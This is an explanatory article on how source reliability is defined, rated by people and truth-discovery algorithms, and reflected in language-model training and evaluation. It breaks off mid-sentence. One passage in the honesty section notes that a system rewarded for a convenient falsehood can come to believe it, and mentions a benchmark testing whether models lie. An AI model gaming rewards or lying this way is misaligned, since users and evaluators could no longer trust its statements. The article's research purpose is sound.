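# What makes text sources reliable for training and evaluating truthful language models

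## What a reliable source is, and how text reaches a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. Developers make one by adjusting its numerical parameters until it fits a very large collection of writing, called the corpus. Much of that writing comes from the web, where people contradict each other, so whether a model gives true answers depends partly on which sources it follows. What makes a source reliable is a different question from what makes a model treat a source as reliable, though the two are easily confused.

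*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, states that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe. InfoWars, a website known for conspiracy theories, states that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. What should a model learn if its training corpus contains both texts?

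A model trained on conflicting claims could learn which claim is more common and repeat it. Or it could learn both claims and who makes them, and continue a CDC page as the CDC would and an InfoWars page as InfoWars would. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each author can hold coherent beliefs, but the articles contradict one another. A model can fit each author separately despite these contradictions. But someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe has not named an author to imitate, and needs the model to have learned which of the two sources is right.

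### Reliability as a rate

A source is whoever or whatever produces a body of text: an author, an outlet, a website, even a whole corpus. Its reliability on a subject is the share of its claims on that subject that are true:

reliability (source, subject) = true claims by the source on the subject ÷ all claims by the source on the subject

Suppose a chess magazine's website has published 200 claims about chess, 190 of them true, and 40 about medicine, 14 of them true. Its reliability is 95% on chess and 35% on medicine. Pooling the two gives 204 out of 240, or 85%, which is wrong for both subjects and would badly mislead a reader with a question about a drug.

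The rate can also change over time, and one agency's website can be right about COVID vaccines but wrong about autism. The CDC's page on autism and vaccines used to say that studies had shown no link between the two. *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2025 the agency replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because research has not ruled out a link. The research had not shifted that way. Eight days later, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) examined 31 studies published since 2010 and found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The same committee had reached that conclusion repeatedly between 2002 and 2012, as WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal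 and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) notes. By July 2026 the CDC had amended its page again but kept the disputed claim, as Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*.

A source's accuracy rate doesn't show how much the source leaves out or how many claims the rate is based on. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a review of algorithms that infer facts from conflicting sources, distinguishes precision (how much of what a source asserts is accurate) from recall (how much of the truth it provides). A site that lists ten true benefits of a drug and omits its one dangerous side effect has perfect precision but not perfect recall. The survey also warns about sources that have made only one or two claims. Even three correct claims out of three are weak evidence of reliability, because a source that is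 right half the time will get that result one time in eight.

The rate also doesn't measure good intentions. In some of the survey's algorithms, "reliability" means the probability that a source intends to tell the truth, or that it both knows the truth and tells it. Under the definition above, a sincere but misinformed blogger is unreliable, while someone who copies out a good encyclopedia is reliable even if their motives are cynical.

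Credibility differs from reliability because it is a judgment that readers make about a source. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) reports that research on credibility has converged on two attributes: expertise, such as status, qualifications or experience, and trustworthiness, meaning that the source seems well-intentioned and unbiased. Readers can attribute both to a source that is mostly wrong. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar distinction for websites between the links that point to a page, which are an external signal, and the correctness of its facts, which is a property of the page itself.

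A single claim is either true or false, but a document or source contains many claims, so its reliability is the proportion that are true. Suppose 95% of a source's claims are true and its errors are independent of one another. A document with 20 claims then has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no errors, so most such documents contain at least one. Developers who add whole documents to a corpus therefore include some false claims even from a good source, and they lose some true claims if they exclude a bad source entirely.

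All of this assumes that somebody can sort true claims from false ones. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) takes the common-sense view that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Since nobody can look up the truth on every question, the paper also describes a "ground truth process", meaning whatever procedure people use to decide that a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Joshi and colleagues use a more practical test and count text as truthful if it is consistent with facts that most experts in the field agree on. That test is workable for vaccines, but it substitutes expert agreement for truth, so a correct dissenter would score badly.

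### Truthfulness and honesty

A truthful model is one whose statements are true, whether or not they match anything the model represents internally. Evans and colleagues define truthfulness alongside two neighbouring properties:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

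A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough. If a model trained on InfoWars comes to believe that vaccines cause cancer and says so, it is honest but wrong. Requiring honesty does not correct the false beliefs a model acquires from bad sources.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because a system rewarded both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness is also easier to check, because the evaluator compares a statement with the world and does not have to settle what it means for a program to believe something. Terms vary between papers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, compares a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and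 its belief with the facts to measure "accuracy", which is close to what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded.

A system that has no beliefs and never states anything satisfies all three definitions, so a useful standard must also require the system to answer questions, while allowing for error. Evans and colleagues therefore want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A false statement is not negligent if the system had good reason to believe the outside source it came from. If there was no good reason to rely on the source, the fault lies with the developer or with whoever instructed the system. The standard can also differ by subject, and be stricter for legal information than for television recommendations.

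This depends heavily on having good reason to rely on a source, and the definition of reliability does not provide that reason. Someone who already knows which of a source's claims are true has no need to consult it.

### Surface features and abstract properties

A reader who cannot check every claim has to rely on signs that tend to accompany true claims, and so does a model during training. Two broad kinds of sign could serve this purpose.

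A surface feature is a property that a reader can identify from the words alone, such as formal style, correct spelling or the presence of a citation. An abstract property depends on how claims relate to each other, to other texts or to evidence, so a reader can't identify it from a single sentence. Examples include internal consistency, agreement with other texts and supporting evidence.

A source can be internally consistent or agree with other text without doing both. It is internally consistent when its claims fit together and follow stable rules. A website that traces every illness to the same imaginary toxin may be entirely consistent, even if no other source shares its view. A source agrees with other text when its claims match what the rest of the corpus contains. A site that reposts whatever is popular will agree with much of the web while contradicting itself from one week to the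 next. Agreement can reflect truth or mere popularity, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether the sources reached their claims separately or copied them.

Evidence that makes a claim more probable is also different from language that only sounds evidence-based. The CDC's revised page, for example, uses the language of scientific caution. In the Spanish-language fact-check *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo*, Rubio (2026) rates the page's new claim false and calls its statement that studies have not ruled out a link a rhetorical trap. Rubio argues that science cannot prove that an association is absent, but accumulated evidence can rule out a hypothesis. The fact-check cites a 2019 study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that covered all children born in Denmark to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010 and found no higher risk of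 autism among the vaccinated. The page's cautious tone makes its claim seem reliable, but the Danish data are evidence against it.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful sources share features, such as formality and consistency with certain facts, that let a model group them into a "truthful persona". They leave open whether this grouping captures truth itself or something superficial that accompanies it. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text because careful people tend to write formally, cite their sources and get their facts right. Separating them requires examples of well-written falsehoods or badly written truths.

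### Where sources enter

Sources can affect a model, or the score that people give it, at four points.

A language model takes in the most text during pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives a total of 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model, from a mix that includes web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic (machine-generated), so the source of a passage may be another program.

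At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "COVID vaccines are". The next word is "safe" in 80 of them, all from health agencies, and "dangerous" in the other 20, all from conspiracy sites. If the model cannot tell the documents apart, it minimizes its average loss on that word by giving "safe" a probability of 0.8 and "dangerous" 0.2, which makes the loss about 0.50 (in natural logarithms). If each document opens with the name of the site, the model can use the name to predict the next word and bring the loss close to zero.

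So next-token prediction favours a model that can recognise its sources. The site's name is a source cue, and an address, a label or a characteristic style can also be one. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the vaccines are safe. If the proportions were reversed, the same procedure would produce a model that gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.8 whenever the cue is missing.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text that developers have chosen for a purpose, often questions paired with the answers they want. A few thousand examples from one source can matter far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The two stages are no longer clearly separate. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pretraining mix that includes instruction-style data of this kind. Its breakdown of that mix lists encyclopedias, news and articles, which many people would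 name first as reliable sources, among the minor categories in a row marked "Etc."

Text can also reach a model after training, when a user or a search tool adds documents to the prompt, the text the model responds to. These documents do not change the model's parameters. The model has to combine the information in them with what it learned in training, and the two may conflict.

The last point of entry is evaluation. To score a model's truthfulness, evaluators write reference answers taken from sources they trust. These sources may never be given to the model, but they determine which of its answers count as mistakes. An evaluator who copied the answer on autism from the CDC's page in October 2025 would mark "vaccines do not cause autism" as correct, while one who copied it two months later might mark the same sentence as unsupported.

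### Reading a model's preferences

Researchers who want to know which source a model follows can ask it questions and read the answers. They also use two finer instruments.

The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a true answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the two tokens of a false answer 0.3 and 0.2. The log-probabilities are about −1.20 and −2.81. The gap of 1.61 means that the model assigns the true answer five times the probability of the false one (0.30 against 0.06). Researchers can make this comparison even when the model would never have produced either answer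 unprompted. Every extra token lowers the total, however, so longer answers are at a disadvantage.

The other instrument is the linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A researcher collects the activations for many statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The researcher then tests the classifier on statements that weren't used to fit it. If it does clearly better than chance, the activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones and that a weighted sum can extract.

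That information may be something other than truth, such as formality, if the true statements in the sample were also the formal ones. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on new topics, or on true and false statements with matched wording. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models navigating simple grid worlds often represent task-relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflects it.

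## How people and cross-checking algorithms identify reliable sources

Checking every claim a source makes is hard, so people estimate its reliability from signs that are easier to observe. Professional raters score a website against a list of criteria, and fact-checkers look up what others have written about it. Truth-discovery algorithms instead compare claims from many sources, estimating at the same time which claims are true and which sources are usually right.

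### Rating websites by published criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, describes how the company's journalists score news websites from 0 to 100. A site gets either all or none of the points for each of nine criteria, and NewsGuard calls it unreliable if it scores below 60. An analyst examines the site and writes an explanation of the score, which senior editors review. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard first asks the publisher for comment.

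NewsGuard groups its criteria under credibility and transparency. Sorting them by the evidence a rater needs gives a different picture:

| Criterion | Points | Evidence a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Outside evidence about the facts |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Mostly outside evidence, such as the study an article describes |
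| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Past corrections on the site, and outside evidence of errors still standing |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Mostly the site: labels and opinionated wording |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Mostly the site: headlines compared with articles |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | The site, plus outside records to confirm the disclosure |
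| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | The site, unless a payment is secret |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | Mostly the site |
| Names content creators | 5 | Mostly the site |

The two criteria that depend most on outside evidence are worth 40 points, and the last six, which a rater can judge largely from the site, are worth 47.5.

A site's score can therefore be far from the share of its claims that are true. A site that publishes enough falsehoods to fail the first criterion but passes all the others scores 78, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". It may also lose the 18 points for responsible reporting because of the same falsehoods, but the remaining 60 points are still too many for NewsGuard to call it unreliable. An accurate site can lose points too. It may fail the corrections criterion if NewsGuard finds no evidence that it publishes at least one correction a year, and it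 loses five points for withholding its reporters' names, even where naming them would put them in danger. NewsGuard acknowledges this last case as a weakness of its system.

Some of what raters look at is also easy to fake. A propagandist can quickly hire a good designer and write a reassuring "about" page, but a reputation takes longer to build. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) had journalists and members of a German state parliament think aloud while judging live news sites. The study identified 11 criteria, six of which Heuer and Glassman consider difficult to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, the sources a site uses, and its reputation. The other five are writing style, self-description, advertisements, ownership, and website design.

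Under Wikipedia's sourcing guideline, editors should use independent, published sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". Its volunteer editors also keep a list of outlets whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, and settle each rating by public discussion. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) collected the English list in March 2023 for *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*. It then contained 184 web domains rated generally reliable, 137 without consensus, 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated (editors should almost never cite them) and 569 blacklisted, usually for spam.

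These ratings can vary by subject and date. Editors treat Fox News as generally unreliable on science and politics, but not on other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, depends on which editors join the discussions, and sometimes few do. According to the list, most editors count a discussion as significant with only two participants if the outlet's name is in the heading. The list also omits most sources. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports Baigutanova and colleagues' finding that only 23% of English Wikipedia articles cited even one source on the list.

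D'Ignazi and colleagues tried to extend the ratings to unlisted domains by studying how editors treat them. Their classifier uses 52 features, such as how long links to a domain survive in articles and what kind of user removes them, but not the domain's own text. On English articles about climate change, it caught 83% of the domains that the list rates as unreliable. Long-surviving links suggested that a domain was reliable, while removal by registered editors suggested that it wasn't. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored about 0.80 in English and other large editions but 0.65 in medium-sized ones. These figures measure how well it reproduces the editors' list, including the list's mistakes. The method is also partly circular, because when editors delete links to an outlet because it is on the list, the classifier learns from those deletions.

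### How far raters agree

If raters are picking up a real difference between outlets, their ratings should be similar. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering a total of 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. After filling in missing ratings statistically, Lin and colleagues found that one underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation. Reuters gets 1.00 on that score and InfoWars gets 0.05.

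The six sets weren't independent, though. One is Media Bias/Fact Check, which *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes as covering more than 2,000 news websites. Another, the Iffy index, is based on Media Bias/Fact Check. A third, compiled in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022), combines several lists, including Media Bias/Fact Check. So half of the sets share some judgments, which explains part of their agreement.

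Comparing that compilation with NewsGuard avoids some of this problem. The two shared 1,677 domains, and their agreement on which ones were untrustworthy had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wikipedia's editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check itself as generally unreliable, and D'Ignazi and colleagues found that the site's ratings match the Wikipedia list only loosely.

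Raters who rank outlets in a similar order can still disagree about which ones are reliable. When Lin and colleagues applied NewsGuard's threshold of 60% to other ratings, 80% of the domains scored by one group of professional fact-checkers fell below it, but only 29% of those scored by the company Ad Fontes Media did. Much of that gap arose because the groups chose different sites to rate, and the fact-checkers' 60 sites were mostly low-quality. But raters can also give the same outlet very different scores. The fact-checkers gave the American site Common Dreams 0.03 out of 1, and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

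Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian news sites with ratings made under the method of the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit. The two agreed on 24 sites, or 77%. NewsGuard passed the remaining seven, and the other method failed them. Chance could account for much of the agreement, because NewsGuard passed 27 of the sites and the other method 20, and raters who passed that many at random would agree on about 61%.

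The two methods agreed most on criteria about single articles, with 97% agreement on sensational language and 94% on headline accuracy. They agreed least on transparency, matching on only 19% of sites for disclosure of funding and 23% for editorial principles. The low agreement on funding seems odd, because whether a site names its funders ought to be easier to settle than whether its language is sensational. Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest that the organisations may have instructed their annotators differently. The two sets of annotators also had different backgrounds and looked at the sites at different times, and the paired criteria on transparency often overlapped only partly.

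Article-level criteria are good candidates for automation because agreement on them is high. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024) reports that a language model's ratings matched those of human annotators on whether an article opens with a factual summary and whether it attacks someone, and matched fairly well on bias and sensational language. However, any program that learns from such ratings will reproduce the raters' judgment, and researchers often use the raters' scores to evaluate results as well. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), for instance, estimates the reliability of news sites from a graph that connects them and compares the results with NewsGuard's scores.

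Fact-checkers who examine single claims also tend to agree. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) describes a comparison of four fact-checking platforms, including Snopes and PolitiFact, whose verdicts were generally consistent. But fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people publish, so researchers rate whole domains. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later collection inspired by Lin and colleagues' work, covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

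A drawback of rating whole domains is that every article on a domain gets the same score. Low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press reports, as Lin and colleagues point out, and reprinting doesn't make those reports less accurate. Averaging scores from more raters wouldn't help with this, and it wouldn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers usually glance at an unfamiliar website, then open new browser tabs and search for what others say about the organisation behind it, rather than studying the site closely as a careful reader might. Wineburg and McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, named this "lateral reading".

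*Lateral Reading* (2017) compared how 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites. In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College's site.

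The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The historians read sources for a living, so a lack of skill in close reading is unlikely to explain the result. Close reading gave them more detail about what the site's owner had chosen to show them. Heuer and Glassman likewise conclude that fact-checkers decided better and faster because they left the site and used other information.

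Ten people is a small group, and the fact-checkers might have known more about organisations of this kind. A later field study makes it less likely that such knowledge fully explains the result. In that study, students across a school district who took lessons in lateral reading in their high-school government classes became significantly better at judging online sources.

Lateral reading lets a reader judge a whole site within minutes, but the judgment can only be as good as the other pages the search finds. Other pages may not mention a new or obscure site at all. If a site's owner also controls several of the pages that praise it, reading more of them makes the reader more confident for no good reason.

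### Working out sources and claims together

A reader who uses lateral reading still needs to know whether the other pages are reliable. Truth-discovery algorithms address this problem without assuming that any source is reliable. They take a table of which sources make which claims, and give each source and each claim a score. They start with a guess, then repeatedly rescore each claim based on the sources that make it and each source based on its claims, until the scores settle.

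TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu describe in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (2008), is an early example. Each source w has a trustworthiness t(w) between 0 and 1. One round has five steps:

1. Convert each source's trustworthiness into a weight: τ(w) = −ln(1 − t(w)).
2. Add up the weights of the sources that make claim f: σ(f) = Σ τ(w).
3. Adjust for other claims g about the same thing: σ*(f) = σ(f) + ρ Σ σ(g) × imp(g→f). The term imp(g→f) is positive if g supports f and negative if g conflicts with it, and ρ sets how much this matters.
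4. Turn the result into a confidence between 0 and 1: s(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ*(f))), where γ is a constant that dampens the scores.
5. Set each source's new trustworthiness t(w) to the average confidence of its claims.

The first step uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the sources' error probabilities. If two sources are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

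Suppose three websites, A, B and C, describe a bridge. A states that it opened in 1931 (claim 1), and B states that it opened in 1932 (claim 2). A and C both state that it is 504 metres long (claim 3). Every source starts at 0.9, with ρ = 0.5, γ = 0.3 and imp = −1 between the two dates.

In the first round, every source has a weight of 2.303. Each date starts with a score of 2.303 and loses half of the other date's score, which leaves 1.151 and gives a confidence of 0.585. Two sources support the length, so its score is 4.605 and its confidence is 0.799. A's new trustworthiness is the average confidence of its two claims, 0.692. B and C made one claim each, so their new values are 0.585 and 0.799, respectively.

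In the second round the weights are 1.179 for A, 0.881 for B and 1.606 for C. The date 1931 now scores 1.179 − 0.440 = 0.739, and 1932 scores 0.881 − 0.589 = 0.291 (calculated from unrounded values). The length scores 2.785.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: opened in 1931 (A) | – | 0.585 | 0.555 |
| Claim 2: opened in 1932 (B) | – | 0.585 | 0.522 |
| Claim 3: 504 metres long (A, C) | – | 0.799 | 0.697 |
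| Source A | 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.626 |
| Source B | 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.522 |
| Source C | 0.9 | 0.799 | 0.697 |

A simple vote on the date would have been a tie, but the algorithm favours 1931 because C agreed with A on a different question. The scores fall because few sources support each claim, and they are better read as a ranking than as probabilities.

The example also shows where the method can go wrong. C ranks as the best source after making only one claim, which another source shared, so a site can rank well by repeating only safe claims. If A and C are both wrong about the length, their agreement still makes A's date look more credible, because the method doesn't check either claim against a measurement of the bridge. The calculation also treats A and C as independent, an assumption that can be badly wrong when sources copy claims.

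Google's Knowledge-Based Trust method, developed by Dong and colleagues, estimates the accuracy of websites in a similar way. Software first extracts the claims from the pages and sometimes misreads them, so the method also has to account for extraction errors. Otherwise, these errors would lower a site's estimated accuracy.

Mukherjee (2017), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities*, also factors in a source's writing style, which TruthFinder does not use. One of his examples is a health forum post whose author took several drugs, felt "demonic" on the sedative Xanax and could feel their skin peeling off. Peeling skin might be a side effect, but the style makes the post hard to believe.

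Mukherjee's model scores statements, posts and users jointly. It rates a statement as more credible when trustworthy users make it in objective language, and a user as more trustworthy when they make credible statements. The language features it uses include style, emotion and subjectivity. Unlike TruthFinder, the model also learns from partial expert knowledge, here lists of known side effects, which ties its scores to established facts.

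In a much simplified version, the log-odds that a statement is true equal 2 × the user's trustworthiness + the post's score for objective language. If two users each have a trustworthiness of 0.5, a calm post that scores 0.5 for language has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% probability of being true. A frantic post that scores −1 has log-odds of 0, or 50%. The language score is useful if calm posts are more accurate. But it makes a frightened patient who had a genuine reaction seem less credible, just as it does someone who made one up. It also adds credibility to false claims written in the style of a drug leaflet.

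### Citations that support a claim and citations that don't

None of these procedures requires a source to show its evidence, although NewsGuard gives credit for good sourcing. A citation appears to show evidence, and both people and programs can easily detect one. Wikipedia requires the cited source to directly support the material in the article, so the presence of a citation is not enough.

A citation may tell a reader very little about whether a claim is true until the reader opens the source. Suppose that 80% of true claims on a website carry a citation, and so do 60% of false ones. A reader who thought a claim had an even chance of being true should raise that estimate to only 57% on seeing a citation (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). Suppose also that the cited works support 70% of all true claims but only 10% of all false ones. A reader who opens the cited work and finds support should raise the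 estimate to about 88%.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers had compared statements in medical journals with the works they cited. Even in these journals, about 17% of the citations did not properly support the statement, and roughly half of those errors were serious. The error rate had not clearly improved over the years.

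In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked by hand four AI systems that cite web pages. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The second figure is lower partly because a sentence can have no citation, or one that supports only part of it.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so current rates may differ.

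All three studies check whether a statement matches the work it cites, not whether the statement is true. An accurate citation of the CDC's revised page on autism would pass this check, but the reader would still have to decide whether the agency was right.

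## What wording reveals about reliability, and what quality filters select

Opening a cited work takes a reader several minutes, so nobody can do it for billions of web pages. A program that judged a document from its wording alone would be much faster. Researchers have tried this with fake-news detectors, which predict whether an article is false. Language model developers use a related method in quality filters, which select the documents that enter a training corpus.

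### Turning style into numbers

A style-based detector converts each text into a list of numbers that describe how its author wrote it, then learns from labelled examples which numbers tend to accompany falsehood. Azevedo, d'Aquin and colleagues (2021), in *LUX (Linguistic aspects Under eXamination)*, describe several such features. To measure subjectivity, a program looks up each word's subjectivity score in a dictionary, adds up the scores and divides by the length of the text. Specificity depends on details such as places, times, sounds and smells. Readability formulas measure complexity, and a simple one called LIX uses only the lengths of words and sentences:

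LIX = words ÷ sentences + 100 × (words of more than six letters ÷ words)

A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 30 long words scores 20 + 30 = 50. One with 10 sentences and 15 long words scores 10 + 15 = 25. Neither score depends on whether the passage is true.

One reason to expect style to help in judging a text's reliability comes from forensic psychology. According to the Undeutsch hypothesis, people's memories of real events differ in content and quality from what they imagine, so a liar's wording might reveal the lie. But this wouldn't help detect a false claim repeated by someone who believes it.

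In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested how well style alone can identify such news. They used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked, from three mainstream publishers and six extremely partisan ones, three left-wing and three right-wing. Their features included short sequences of letters, common function words, parts of speech, ten readability formulas, the share of quoted words and the length of paragraphs. They always tested the classifier on publishers that were not in its training data, so it couldn't rely on recognising a particular outlet's style.

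The classifier distinguished partisan articles from mainstream ones with 75% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing "mainstream". It failed to distinguish true partisan articles from false ones. Its accuracy on that task was 55%, lower than the 61% for calling every article true.

These two results explain how a detector can seem to recognise falsehood without doing so. Of the 299 articles in the collection that were false or partly false, 291 came from the partisan publishers. A program that flagged every partisan article would catch 97% of them, but it would also flag 458 articles that the journalists had rated mostly true.

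### Unfamiliar outlets and subjects

Most large news collections for training detectors of unreliable news label each article with the rating of the outlet that published it, rather than fact-checking the article itself. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* report that was labelled unreliable in one collection.

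With labels like these, a detector can do well by learning to recognise outlets. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to classify articles as reliable or unreliable, with an equal number of each. Its accuracy was 97% on articles from the outlets it was trained on, but averaged 80% on articles from other outlets and varied widely depending on the outlets chosen. When the model was given only headlines, the same change lowered accuracy from 85% to 70%.

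A detector can also learn subjects instead of style. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the headlines in another collection, and it was right about 78% of the time. A much larger model that was also given the articles reached only 81%. The words that counted most heavily towards "unreliable" included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner", because the fact-checkers behind the collection had investigated a lot of celebrity gossip. Those words would also count against an accurate report about Brad Pitt.

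Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, tested these kinds of unfamiliarity separately. They trained a mid-sized language model on news articles labelled with their outlets' Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, holding back a different group of articles each time. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Articles held back from training | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the held-back articles |
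|---|---|---|
| Articles about the COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Less common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Less prolific outlets | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Outlets rated "questionable source" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The COVID-19 result is the most revealing because the model's score did not fall, even though the pandemic produced thousands of new claims whose truth it could not have learned. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established outlets wrote about the pandemic much as they had about everything else. If so, the model was recognising ways of writing, and the truth of the new claims had little effect on its outputs.

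The weak result for "questionable" outlets fits this explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues think these outlets are hard to detect because they deliberately imitate reliable ones, whereas conspiracy sites mostly write about other subjects. The model seems to have learned something that many unreliable outlets share, rather than simply memorising individual outlets, since it scored only 0.18 when the researchers trained it to name the publisher of each article. But what it learned helped much less with outlets whose politics were missing from the training articles.

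On a smaller sample, models that reason at length before answering did better than the specially trained one. DeepSeek's model scored 0.52 and a small Gemini model 0.46, against 0.41. Their reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article, drawing on prior knowledge of their reputations. Some of their advantage therefore probably came from this knowledge, and using it is closer to lateral reading than to judging style.

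### True and false answers from the same writer

Articles from different outlets differ in many ways besides whether they are true, so a fairer test of wording would compare true and false statements by the same writer. Language models make this easy because they can produce both.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues had a model called Grover answer questions about CNN articles. People labelled each answer true or false, and the researchers trained a version of Grover to predict the labels. It was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length. False answers were longer on average because an answer counted as false if any part of it was wrong. A program that used length alone was 56% accurate, and Grover's accuracy fell to 62% on short false answers.

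The same system reached 83% when distinguishing the machine's answers from human ones, so the wording was a much better sign of who wrote a sentence than of whether it was true. Two volunteers also tried to find the false answers. One saw only the text and scored 0.68 on the combined measure of precision and recall, slightly below the system. The other could look things up and scored 0.84. Two volunteers are too few for a precise comparison, and the models date from 2019, but the advantage of using outside sources is what one would expect from lateral reading.

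Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, were more hopeful about predicting truth from wording. They gave four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They then used a classifier to predict whether each answer was true from only 220 linguistic features, such as the number of adjectives and the variety of words. It was 75.6% accurate on answers from the largest model, Davinci.

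However, most of GPT-3's answers were untruthful, so always guessing "untruthful" would also do well. Using the counts that Lee and colleagues give, it is possible to work out how well:

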